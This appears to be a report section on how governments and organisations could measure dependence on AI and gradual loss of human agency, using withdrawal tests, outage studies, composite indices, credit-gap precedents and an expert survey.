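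The first version of the index has four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. It would miss concentration within the technology sector, because the sector would still count as one group if every AI company in the world merged. Kim and colleagues recognise that the groups are not uniform and suggest that the final index could divide the sector into, for example, ten parts. That would greatly increase the work. Four groups have 12 one-way relations between them, and each relation has six components, which makes 72 entries. Thirteen groups would have 156 relations and 936 entries.

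Kim and colleagues' index had no scores when they published the proposal in 2025. They had taken the first of ten steps that an OECD handbook recommends for building an index, developing the theory. For the remaining steps, they propose the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone else's. The experts would choose the groups, indicators and data sources. Kim and colleagues warn that the components may not be comparable, a common problem with composite indices.

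Kim and colleagues do not want the index to reach zero, because some differences in power are desirable. For instance, governments should have more power than companies to make regulations. They already conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, based on changes in resources such as growing private investment and more capable models. The index would be more valuable if it could show whether those resources had changed what governments and universities do.

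### Whether open-weight models reduce dependence

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices. The FSB expects these open-weight models to make customers less dependent on individual suppliers, and Japanese financial firms have told their regulator that they use open-source options for this reason. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked models on one public leaderboard had open-source licences, although closed models were more widely used.

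How much an open-weight model helps depends on what fails. The benefits office from the earlier examples clears 1,000 claims a week with AI, and its remaining staff could clear 300 without it. Suppose an open-weight model could clear 800:

| What the office loses | Best fallback | Dependence (claims lost per week) |
|---|---|---|
| Its AI supplier, with no open-weight model ready | Staff, 300 claims | 700 |
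| Its AI supplier, with an open-weight model ready | Open-weight model, 800 claims | 200 |
| The cloud that hosts both models | Staff, 300 claims | 700 |
| Permission to use AI for claims at all | Staff, 300 claims | 700 |

The open-weight model greatly reduces the office's dependence on one supplier, but it does not reduce the office's dependence on AI. It protects against a cloud failure only if the office can run the model somewhere else.

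If the office ran the model on its own computers, it would no longer depend on the cloud. Small models make this cheaper because they need much less computing power. The office would still have to buy chips from a concentrated market, but the chips it already owned would keep working if the manufacturer stopped deliveries. It would then have months or years to find a replacement, instead of the hours it would have if it lost cloud access. Moving dependence from the cloud to chips can therefore be worthwhile, even though the chip market is more concentrated.

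Open-weight models can also create a shared weakness. If thousands of organisations run copies of the same model, they all inherit its errors and security flaws. A company that runs a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but organisations that run their own copies must each install the fix, and some never will.

Regulators may also find these copies harder to count. The EU's registers list contracts, and a bank can download an open-weight model without signing a contract with its developer. If many banks switched from a closed model to the same open-weight model, the registers might show them relying on fewer AI suppliers even though they were just as exposed to a single model's faults. Regulators would have to ask banks directly which models they run and on whose computers.

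A working fallback also requires more than a copy of the weights. In the example, the office can clear 800 claims a week with the open-weight model only if it has already connected the model to its records, checked the model's decisions and trained someone to run it. If that work would take three months, the office's dependence on its supplier remains 700 claims a week until the work is finished.

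## Testing whether people could do the work without AI

An organisation can find out whether its fallback works by switching off the AI system and using the fallback. This is the most direct test of dependence because it measures both quantities in the definition, performance with the AI system and performance with the best alternative. Skill tests and supplier registers can miss practical obstacles. A hospital may have capable nurses and a second software supplier but still struggle because the printed forms are out of date or nobody has authority to call in extra staff.

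A withdrawal test should record how far output falls, how long recovery takes and what the disruption costs. Recovery includes the time staff need to get the fallback running and, once the AI returns, to clear the backlog. The organisation also has to specify what it is removing, since losing one supplier may be much easier to handle than losing all AI.

### A yearly test for hospital triage

In triage, emergency staff decide which patients to treat first. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that suggests how urgent each case is, and a nurse confirms the decision. About 20 patients arrive in a busy hour. If necessary, the hospital can send up to 8 of them, with minor complaints, to nearby clinics. It could run the test as follows:

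1. Set the minimum acceptable service in advance. Here, nurses must assess at least 12 patients an hour, each within 15 minutes of arrival.
2. Switch to the fallback for a full shift. Nurses follow a printed protocol and don't see the AI's suggestions. The system keeps running in the background, where a senior doctor can see its output and step in if it flags an emergency that the nurses have missed.
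3. Measure speed, waiting times and errors. Doctors who don't know whether the nurse had AI later judge how urgent each case was. The AI's suggestions can't serve as the answer key, because they may be wrong.
4. Record how long the nurses took to reach the minimum service, how much overtime they worked and how long the queue took to clear.
5. Repeat the test every year with similar staffing and at a similar time of year.

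These invented results show what the test could reveal:

| Year | Patients assessed per hour with AI | Without AI | Fallback output as a share of output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The hospital's everyday statistics show no change over the three years, but its dependence on AI has risen from 4 patients an hour to 10. If the hospital recorded only whether it passed each test, it would see two passes and then a failure. By recording the actual figures, it can tell after the second test that it is at risk of failing the next one, because another fall of 3 patients an hour would take the department below its minimum of 12.

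The length of the test matters too. In year 3, 12 patients an hour need assessing but the nurses can manage only 10, so the queue grows by 2 people an hour. After one hour, a new arrival would wait 12 minutes, which is within the limit. After six hours, the wait would be 72 minutes. The fallback would therefore pass a one-hour exercise that checked only waiting times, but fail during a normal shift.

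Even a full shift is too short to measure how often nurses miss a life-threatening condition. In eight hours at 13 patients an hour, they would see about 100 people, of whom perhaps five would have such a condition. The hospital could also test nurses on written cases with known answers, both with and without AI.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages sometimes provide an unplanned test of how people manage without AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used outages of ChatGPT to examine whether investors relied on it. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that the study covered eight outages during American trading hours in 2023, lasting between 18 minutes and four hours. Trading volume during the outages was about 10 per cent below average. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, when investors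 had something new to interpret.

The effect appeared only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for analysis and not to place orders. The delay also means that a very short outage could fail to reveal dependence. If trading is normal for 30 minutes and then about 13 per cent lower, the average fall is 10 per cent over a two-hour outage but zero over an 18-minute one.

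In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found that trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent among retail investors, who trade with their own money. Cheng and colleagues found a stronger effect for companies whose shareholders included more institutions that trade frequently.

Less trading doesn't necessarily hurt investors, since someone who waits two hours to trade may do just as well. Share prices are better evidence of harm to the market, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds signs that they took longer to reflect new information during outages. The 2023 estimates may not apply to investors now, who probably use AI more but also have more chatbots to switch to.

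### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy provided a longer test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the end of March until 28 April 2023. The authority gave no warning and acted for reasons unrelated to productivity, so researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours without worrying that Italian firms had prepared for the ban or that economic trouble had prompted it.

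Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first four working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output on each of the first two days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes.

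Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, examined the whole ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. They compared Italian GitHub users with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced programming activity by 6.4 per cent. They also found that novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts the earlier finding. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to observe work that cycles through design, coding, testing and feedback. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures, so the length of time studied may not explain the whole disagreement.

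The choice of measure clearly affected one result. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in a 2023 version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that output fell by around 50 per cent for two days. They measured output as the chance that a programmer with a listed employer would publish a software release on a given day, which was normally only 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no clear fall. An organisation running its own test should choose its main measure beforehand, so that it can't pick the most or least alarming one afterwards.

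The 6.4 per cent figure averages people who used ChatGPT with people who didn't. If a quarter of the Italian programmers had used it and the ban affected nobody else, users would have lost about 26 per cent on average. Other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot, also stayed available, and programmers could still reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues' checks suggest that such workarounds made little difference to their estimate. Still, the ban removed only one chatbot, so its effect doesn't show how much programmers depended on AI as a whole.

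Bonabi and colleagues also report an 8.4 per cent decline in skill acquisition, which they measured by whether programmers used languages new to them. Someone who writes in a new language with ChatGPT's help may be unable to do so alone. Part of the decline could therefore reflect dependence on ChatGPT rather than a loss of learning.

Investors also responded to the ban. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the stock market values of Italian firms. A summary by Washington University in St. Louis (2023) reports that the ban hurt firms' productivity. However, share prices mainly reflect investors' expectations, and nobody knew how long the ban would last.

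ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few people could have lost skills or dismissed experienced colleagues because of the chatbot. A similar ban today would probably be more disruptive, especially if it covered every AI system.

### Why a short outage understates the cost of a long one

People can get through a short interruption in AI access by putting work off. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea, mostly students, to do without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or dropped them, and one stopped polishing emails to a professor. Participants often underestimated how long work would take, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime to compensate. Another said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment.

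The study didn't measure output. It had only ten volunteers, and they knew when their chatbots would return, so it can't show how a workforce would cope with losing AI unexpectedly. But it identifies problems that wouldn't show up in a simple output figure. A department might handle the usual number of cases for four days by lowering its standards and postponing training, but it couldn't do so for a year. Some participants also benefited, because they found other people more helpful than a chatbot.

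Backlogs make long outages disproportionately expensive. The benefits office from the earlier examples receives 1,000 claims a week, and its staff can clear 300 without AI. Suppose that the AI system, once it returns, can clear 1,050 a week, so the office can reduce its backlog by 50:

| Length of outage | Backlog | Time to clear it | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 140 claims | 2.8 weeks | 210 claim-weeks |
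| Four weeks | 2,800 claims | 56 weeks | 84,000 claim-weeks |

A claim-week is one claim waiting one extra week. The second outage is 20 times as long as the first but causes 400 times as many claim-weeks of delay, because more claims wait and each waits longer.

The delay could be shorter if staff improve with practice during those four weeks or the office brings back retired caseworkers, and longer if staff become exhausted. A one-day test can't show which effect is stronger, so an organisation that could plausibly lose its AI for a month should occasionally test a small team for several weeks.

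### Major outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages of AI services have given organisations many chances to observe their fallbacks. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes US data from Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. The data show how often a service received more than ten times its median number of reports in a day. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

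User growth may explain part of the increase. Daily reports about Claude tripled between February and March 2026. If the median covers the whole period, reports about a fast-growing service would cross the threshold more easily later in the period, even if the service failed no more often.

Cloud failures can also disrupt AI services. A failure at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 reports from the US on Downdetector, and one at Microsoft Azure nine days later led to almost 96,000.

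On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error at OpenAI lasted about 34 minutes, while some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed a failure at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies using the centre. It was not publicly known whether the three outages shared a cause.

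Whatever the cause, a second chatbot was an unreliable fallback that morning. One participant in the Korean study preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok rather than ask another person.

These records show when services failed and how many people complained, but not how much work stopped. Each time a service fails, employers could cheaply fill that gap by recording what staff did instead, how much they completed and how long the backlog lasted. Unlike a planned exercise, a real outage gives staff no time to prepare.

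### Existing exercises in aviation, hospitals and banking

Airlines, hospitals and banks already practise for the loss of important systems. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The alert was only advice, but US rules separately require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. The simulator sessions resemble a withdrawal test because pilots work without the autopilot. Given Casner and colleagues' results, the sessions should also test whether pilots can keep track of the plane's position without automated help.

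Hospitals have downtime procedures for when electronic records are unavailable, usually based on printed forms and backup copies of recent records. American hospitals must have such contingency plans, and federal safety guides recommend drills. Shutting down the records system would remove any AI built into it, but a separate AI tool that reads scans might keep running, and staff could still consult a chatbot on their phones.

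British rules come close to the first step of the triage test. Banks must set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they could accept, for each important service. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. They can do some of the testing on paper. The EU's DORA rules require financial firms to test their technology continuity plans, including switching to backup systems, at least once a year.

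None of these rules specifically requires an exercise without AI. A bank could pass a test by switching to a backup data centre that runs the same model as the main one. Shelby's firm with no fallback for its payment monitoring might pass such a test every year. Regulators could close this gap by adding to existing exercises a scenario in which every AI system is unavailable but all other technology works.

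### Testing whether people could decide again

An organisation can maintain its output without restoring human control. Nurses who follow a protocol that an AI system wrote may keep seeing patients at the usual rate while the AI's choices still determine who gets treated first. Moon and Boudreaux, whose coalition metrics measure formal decision-making power, therefore recommend that the benchmark be whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if its loss of agency accelerated. They argue that this would require expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", meaning arrangements for debating and settling matters.

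Suppose a city council relies on AI to draft its budget. It could test its officials by asking them to prepare the transport budget without AI, starting from the original accounts. Outside reviewers would check whether the officials could explain existing commitments, produce realistic alternatives and bring them to a council vote by the legal deadline. The council could hold every vote on its real budget and still fail this test if none of its officials could write an alternative without AI.

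RAND's planned agency audits would instead forecast how each new model might affect human decisions. In June 2026, Boudreaux told RAND that it was still developing the audits and that governments, companies and researchers could use them. Yearly withdrawal tests could show whether a forecast was right for a particular organisation.

The council should pass the test if its officials can produce a sound budget with ordinary spreadsheets, even if nobody remembers the procedure they used before AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) reason similarly about whole societies. They regard disempowerment as permanent only if people lose every realistic way to restore their influence, and they observe that a society recovering from collapse need not recreate its old institutions.

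### What withdrawal tests miss

Tests can harm the people an AI system normally helps. If the triage system prevents one missed emergency per 1,000 patients, turning it off for one 100-patient shift a year would cause an average of 0.1 additional missed emergencies per hospital, or one a year across ten hospitals. The senior doctor in the background would prevent some of these. Hospitals should start with simulated patients and move to a live test only when the fallback works in simulation. Banks and tax offices can have staff redo past cases, where mistakes cost nobody money.

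Tests also take staff time, and the people most dependent on AI may avoid them. METR (2026) encountered such avoidance in an experiment that randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The experiment had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A growing number of developers declined to participate because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

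Among developers who had taken part in an earlier METR study, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. METR thinks the benefit could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from its data. Lower pay than in the earlier study probably also discouraged some developers from taking part. An employer can reduce this selection bias by choosing staff and tasks at random, including the tasks that people least want to do without AI.

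Preparation creates another bias. A hospital that knows the date of its test may schedule its best nurses and rehearse the protocol the day before. The result would show how well the hospital copes with notice, which is useful for a planned shutdown but not for a sudden failure. A regulator could announce the month, choose the day at random, and require the hospital to use its normal rota. Regular testing also gives staff practice, which slowed skill loss in the simulations described earlier, so a department that is tested every year may cope better than departments that never are.

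No organisation can test on its own for a failure that affects many sectors at once. In the triage example, the hospital needs to assess only 12 of its 20 hourly arrivals because clinics can take the other 8. If the clinics also lose their AI and turn those patients away, the hospital must assess all 20. It would then fail even in year 1, when its nurses could manage only 16 an hour.

A government could look for such conflicts by comparing organisations' fallback plans. If ten hospitals each plan to call the same 30 agency nurses, the region has 30 extra nurses, not 300. A joint paper exercise would reveal this without switching off any AI systems, though it couldn't show how well the nurses would work or how patients would behave. The outages of September 2026 lasted only a few hours, so they are little evidence of what would happen if hospitals, banks and government offices all lost AI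 for a month.

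## Combining the indicators and setting warning levels

A government that measured delegated authority, unaided skill, supplier concentration and fallback capacity every year would still have to decide whether to combine the results into one score, and how bad they must get before it issues a warning. Bank supervisors made similar decisions about debt, but they could study dozens of past banking crises. No society has yet lost control of its institutions through dependence on AI, so nobody can check a warning level against past cases.

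### The metrics Kulveit and colleagues propose

In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for the economy, culture and politics. Only one of these five is clearly a stock:

| Proposed metric | Type | A stock closer to dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Ratio of two flows | Share of current output that firms could not produce without AI |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Ratio of two flows | Number of decision types that firms could not take back |
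| Spending by AI without human supervision | Flow | Total amount that AI systems may spend without approval |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI makes | Ratio, usually of two flows | Number of people able to make such content without AI |
| Complexity of legislation | Stock | Number of officials who can explain the law without AI |

The difference between what AI systems spend unsupervised and what they are allowed to spend matters when a trend reverses. Unsupervised spending could fall from £10 million to £8 million a month while companies raise the total allowed from £20 million to £50 million.

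Data on all five are thin. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, so they don't separate AI's earnings from company profits. The 2025 edition of the international standard for these accounts recommends showing AI separately within software, but that would measure investment in AI, not its contribution to output. Business surveys usually ask whether firms use AI, not which decisions it makes. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard introduced systems for recognising payments by AI agents. These could help measure spending, although a person may have approved a payment that an agent made.

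Estimates of AI's share of content depend heavily on what analysts count. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were AI-generated, but that they accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening. Kulveit and colleagues sensibly restrict their metric to content that many people consume.

Legislation has the longest record. The Mercatus Center, an American research institute, counts more than a million words such as "shall" and "must" in US federal regulations. But this complexity is a weak proxy for lost human control, because most of the rules predate modern AI and AI may help citizens understand them.

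A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, applies the same idea. Its stated purpose is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, alongside news about gradual disempowerment. An archived copy from May 2026 shows only the word "Loading" in place of three indicators and the news. The site may have worked normally for visitors, since archived pages often fail to fetch live data, but readers can't use that copy to see how the indicators have changed. A dashboard for tracking slow change should publish its past values in a downloadable file.

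Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also don't know where the critical thresholds lie.

### Why more AI use can mean more human power or less

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticises many proposed metrics for not separating empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have lost control of the work or may be getting more done.

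Three hypothetical parliamentary committees show the difficulty. Each could assess 40 bills a year before it had AI, and each now uses AI on every bill:

| | Committee A | Committee B | Committee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills assessed each year with AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bills members could assess without AI | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Share of planted errors members catch | 90% | 90% | 20% |

AI usage is 100 per cent in committees A, B and C, but its effects differ. AI has made committee A more powerful. Its members examine more bills and notice mistakes, and they could return to their old workload. Committee B has the same power while the AI works but would lose most of it in an outage. Committee C could manage without AI, but in practice it approves most of what the system produces.

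The forum post suggests several kinds of extra evidence, including interviews. These could establish what AI replaced, for example whether committee B dismissed its researchers. But interviews are slow, and people may not admit to approving reports without reading them.

Self-reports are cheaper to collect. *I started with a workplace question* describes a study that found a set of related, self-reported signs of cognitive dependency. It says that the study doesn't prove AI caused them, and that a brief review of AI's work may be appropriate for some tasks. It calls for long-term tests of whether people can challenge AI's answers and work without it. In the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, many participants felt that a recommendation was their own after AI had shaped it, which is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

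*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that self-reports are especially unreliable for culture, because culture forms the preferences that people use to judge it. Someone who gradually comes to prefer AI-written songs will not report a loss. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a critic could treat every satisfied answer as further evidence of AI's influence. Researchers could record people's tastes now, ask the same people again in five years, and compare those who encountered more AI-made culture with those who encountered less. That might show that AI had changed their tastes, but not whether the change was bad.

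Another test is whether people can predict what a system will do. The forum post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who selects from whatever an AI generates. A ministry could ask officials to predict an AI system's decisions on 100 new cases. If the system approves 90 per cent of applications, an official who always guesses "approve" will be right about 90 times, so the ministry should look for scores well above that. Even a high score would not show that officials control the system, because people can predict decisions they have no power to change.

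Formal measures of power try to count what people could achieve. The version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* starts with a person's chance of attaining each goal they might have. In simplified form, with its recommended setting:

**individual power = log₂ (sum of the squared chances of attaining each goal)**

Someone who could attain any of eight goals for certain has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the chance of attaining each goal is only 50 per cent, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2 and the person's power is 1 bit, the same as for two certain goals. The full formula also gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach.

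According to the forum post, a person holding a remote control to the universe isn't very powerful without knowing what the buttons do. This formula can account for that ignorance because it uses a model of how people actually behave. But analysts also need a model of how the world responds, and building both is feasible for a simple game but far from feasible for a country.

The formula also counts help from AI as part of a person's power, so someone who can do nothing alone but has an obedient AI system would score highly. To measure dependence, analysts would have to calculate power twice, with the system and without it. A fall from 3 bits to 1 would mean that losing the system reduced the person's power from the equivalent of eight goals they were certain to achieve to two.

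Even good measures of individuals may miss a change in society. *Who's in Charge?* describes how teams of people and AI might win customers by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. A survey of these teams could find them content while the economy as a whole moved away from what people value.

### What averages hide

Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 to 1 as shorthand for effective human agency, but note that it leaves open how influence is distributed and which decisions people can still contest. A single score for dependence would have a similar problem. Suppose a government scores three countries on delegated authority, lost skill and supplier concentration, in that order, with 1 as the worst score:

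| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 0, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| All three multiplied | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Lost skill × concentration | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The three countries have the same mean score, but country A has the highest maximum. Ranking it as the most dependent on that basis is reasonable if one weakness is enough to cause serious harm. For example, a single supplier's failure might shut down every hospital.

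Multiplying the scores for lost skills, supplier concentration and delegated authority makes sense only if harm requires all three weaknesses at once. This method ranks country A as safer than country B, and gives country C a score of 0 because C has delegated no authority. Yet country C is the most exposed to a supplier's failure, since its staff have lost skills and its suppliers are concentrated. Multiplying only those two scores shows this. A government should multiply weaknesses only where it can explain how one makes the other worse, and should report delegated authority separately.

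The ranking also depends on whether analysts multiply weaknesses or strengths. Since 2010, the United Nations' Human Development Index has used a geometric mean of health, education and income, so that a high score in one can't fully make up for a low score in another. If the government subtracts each weakness from 1 to get a strength and takes the geometric mean of the strengths, country A scores 0.40, country C 0.50 and country B 0.57. Country A is now the weakest, although multiplying weaknesses made it look safer than country B.

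None of these rules can establish that a score of 0.9 for concentration is as bad as 0.9 for lost skill. The AI Power Disparity Index has the same problem with its components. Publishing the separate scores next to any total would at least let readers see which judgement produced the ranking.

### How well the credit-to-GDP gap predicted banking crises

The credit-to-GDP gap is a useful precedent because it turns a stock, debt, into a warning. Analysts divide the debt of households and non-financial companies by annual GDP, then subtract the long-run trend:

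**gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − its long-run trend**

If debt is 150 per cent of GDP and the trend is 138 per cent, the gap is 12 percentage points. A statistical filter estimates the trend from the data available at the time. Analysts set the filter so that the trend changes slowly, because credit booms last much longer than ordinary business cycles.

International banking rules from 2010 use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The suggested extra is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and rises steadily to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so it is 1.25 per cent at 6 points. Regulators can depart from the guide if other evidence supports a different amount.

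Borio and Lowe (2002), at the Bank for International Settlements, tested the gap on 34 countries from 1960 to 1999. A threshold of 4 points signalled almost 80 per cent of banking crises and gave a false alarm about 18 per cent of the time. Later research by Borio, Drehmann and colleagues, which informed the 2010 rules, found the gap was the best single guide to when banks should build up capital.

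Even with that record, most alarms could be false. If a crisis follows 40 of every 1,000 years of country data, the gap would correctly flag 32 of those 40 years, but also about 173 of the other 960. Only about one alarm in six would be correct. Borio and Lowe reduced false alarms by also requiring unusually high asset prices, but this also missed more crises.

A dashboard with many AI indicators would face a trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings. If ten independent indicators each give a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, there will be at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of years. Requiring at least two alarms in the same year before issuing a warning cuts this to about 9 per cent, but could miss a country with one severe weakness.

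Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap could be as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. Repullo and Saurina (2011) showed that the gap often moves in the opposite direction to economic growth, so following it mechanically could raise capital requirements in a downturn. Drehmann and Yetman (2018) defended the gap, finding that no alternative they tested clearly predicted crises better.

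Subtracting a trend would be particularly risky when measuring dependence on AI. If a country's fallback capacity fell by 3 percentage points every year for 20 years, the trend would fall with it, and the gap between them would stay near zero while the country lost 60 points of capacity. Supervisors should therefore watch the level of capacity as well as its distance from the trend.

### Warning levels without past crises

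Borio and colleagues could choose thresholds by checking which ones would have caught past financial crises with the fewest false alarms. There are no comparable crises of AI dependence from which to calculate a threshold's detection rate or false alarm rate. Simulations can supply thresholds, but those depend on assumptions nobody has tested on real societies.

Organisations can instead start from the service they must be able to provide without AI:

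**warning level = minimum capacity + yearly decline × years needed to rebuild**

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples must be able to process 250 urgent claims a week in an emergency. Its weekly capacity without AI falls by 20 claims each year, and training new caseworkers takes three years. It should start training when capacity falls to 250 + 20 × 3 = 310. Its present capacity of 300 is above the minimum, but the office is already late, because capacity would fall to 240 before the new caseworkers were ready. If its test results can be wrong by up to 15 claims, a cautious manager would set the warning level at 325.

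This method requires setting a minimum, but not predicting a disaster. A minimum is easier to set for claims or hospital patients than for influence over culture or the state. How much say people should keep over culture and the state is a political question that statistics can't settle.

### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues (2009) reviewed this effect, called critical slowing down, in ecosystems, the climate and other fields. As the forces that pull a system back to normal weaken, each measurement becomes more similar to the one before, and fluctuations grow.

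For example, suppose half of any disturbance remains after a week. If the system weakens until 90 per cent remains after a week, a disturbance will take nearly seven weeks to halve. Typical fluctuations will also be about twice as large if the random shocks stay the same size.

Experiments have found such signals. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and detected warnings more than a year before its food web finished changing. Veraart and colleagues (2012) exposed cyanobacteria to increasing light stress and found that they recovered more slowly from disturbances as they neared collapse.

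The skill models suggest that dependence on AI could behave similarly. In Park and colleagues' equations, a small rise in delegation takes twice as long to fade at an AI capability of 0.9 as at 0.8. But random variation pushed some of their simulated people into full reliance before the skilled state became unstable, and a sudden shift like that may come without warning.

To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of a disturbance that remains after one period, analysts would need about 250 measurements before the rise and 250 after it. Collecting that many would take almost ten years with weekly measurements and 500 years with yearly withdrawal tests.

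False alarms are also likely. Complaints about an AI service might fluctuate more because it has more users or more frequent outages, even if users are no less able to cope. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that researchers who study only systems that collapsed can mistake chance patterns for warnings. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that stock markets became more variable before crashes but did not recover more slowly from shocks.

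Withdrawal tests are a more practical way to observe recovery. If nurses take 40 minutes to reach the minimum service in one year's test, 60 in the next and 90 in the one after, the hospital has a problem it should fix, even if it doesn't know whether a tipping point is near.

### Gaming, confidential data and delay

Once a measure becomes a target, people may improve the figure without improving what it represents. English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006) reported that some services recorded a suspicious cluster of responses just under eight minutes and very few just over.

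AI indicators would be easy to manipulate in similar ways. If a regulator required staff to override at least 5 per cent of AI recommendations, a manager could tell them to reject 50 harmless recommendations in every 1,000 and let every serious error through. Outside auditors could make this harder by running their own unannounced tests. Regulators could also leave some indicators free of penalties, so that organisations have less reason to hide a decline.

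Much of the necessary data belongs to companies. Governments can often compel firms to answer statistical surveys, but statistics offices usually withhold a total if readers could use it to work out one company's figures. They are most likely to do this when a few companies dominate a market, which is also when the public has most reason to want the data. A government could give regulators the full figures and publish broad ranges, or require the largest suppliers to disclose their own figures.

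Official statistics may also arrive too late. Suppose AI's share of some type of decision rises by 1 percentage point a month, and a statistics office publishes each year's average nine months after the year ends. The average matches the share in the middle of the year, so it is 15 points too low on publication day and 27 points too low just before the next release. A small monthly survey with a margin of error of 5 points would be more useful, even though each result is less precise.

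### What 272 experts expect

Where data are missing, governments can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, the repeated anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues propose for their power index. For each of 24 risks, participants with relevant expertise divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and global democratic collapse.

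One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. A total of 127 participants claimed expertise in it. The experts' average probability that this risk causes catastrophic harm by 2030 was between about 5 and 10 per cent, assuming governments and organisations take pragmatic steps to reduce AI risks. In that scenario, all 24 risks reached at least 5 per cent and five exceeded 10 per cent. Loss of agency was not among the top five risks for expected severity without new mitigations, or among the five that participants most often chose as a top concern.

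These figures record what experts believe, not how much agency people have lost. According to MIT FutureTech, the question was how likely each level of harm is "over the next 5 years". Harm over a period is a flow, so an expert who expected people to give up most of their influence by 2030, but to suffer for it only in the 2040s, could honestly give a low probability. One participant predicted that loss of agency would be neglected during these five years, even though they might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

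The severity scale also fits gradual disempowerment poorly. It includes democratic norms and human rights but has no separate category for people who grow richer while losing influence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may find gradual social changes harder to picture on the scale than security threats. This might help explain why overreliance on AI ranked eighth among participants' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. The gap may also arise because participants could choose top concerns outside their own expertise.

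The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the 24 probabilities overlap, so nobody should combine them into an overall figure.

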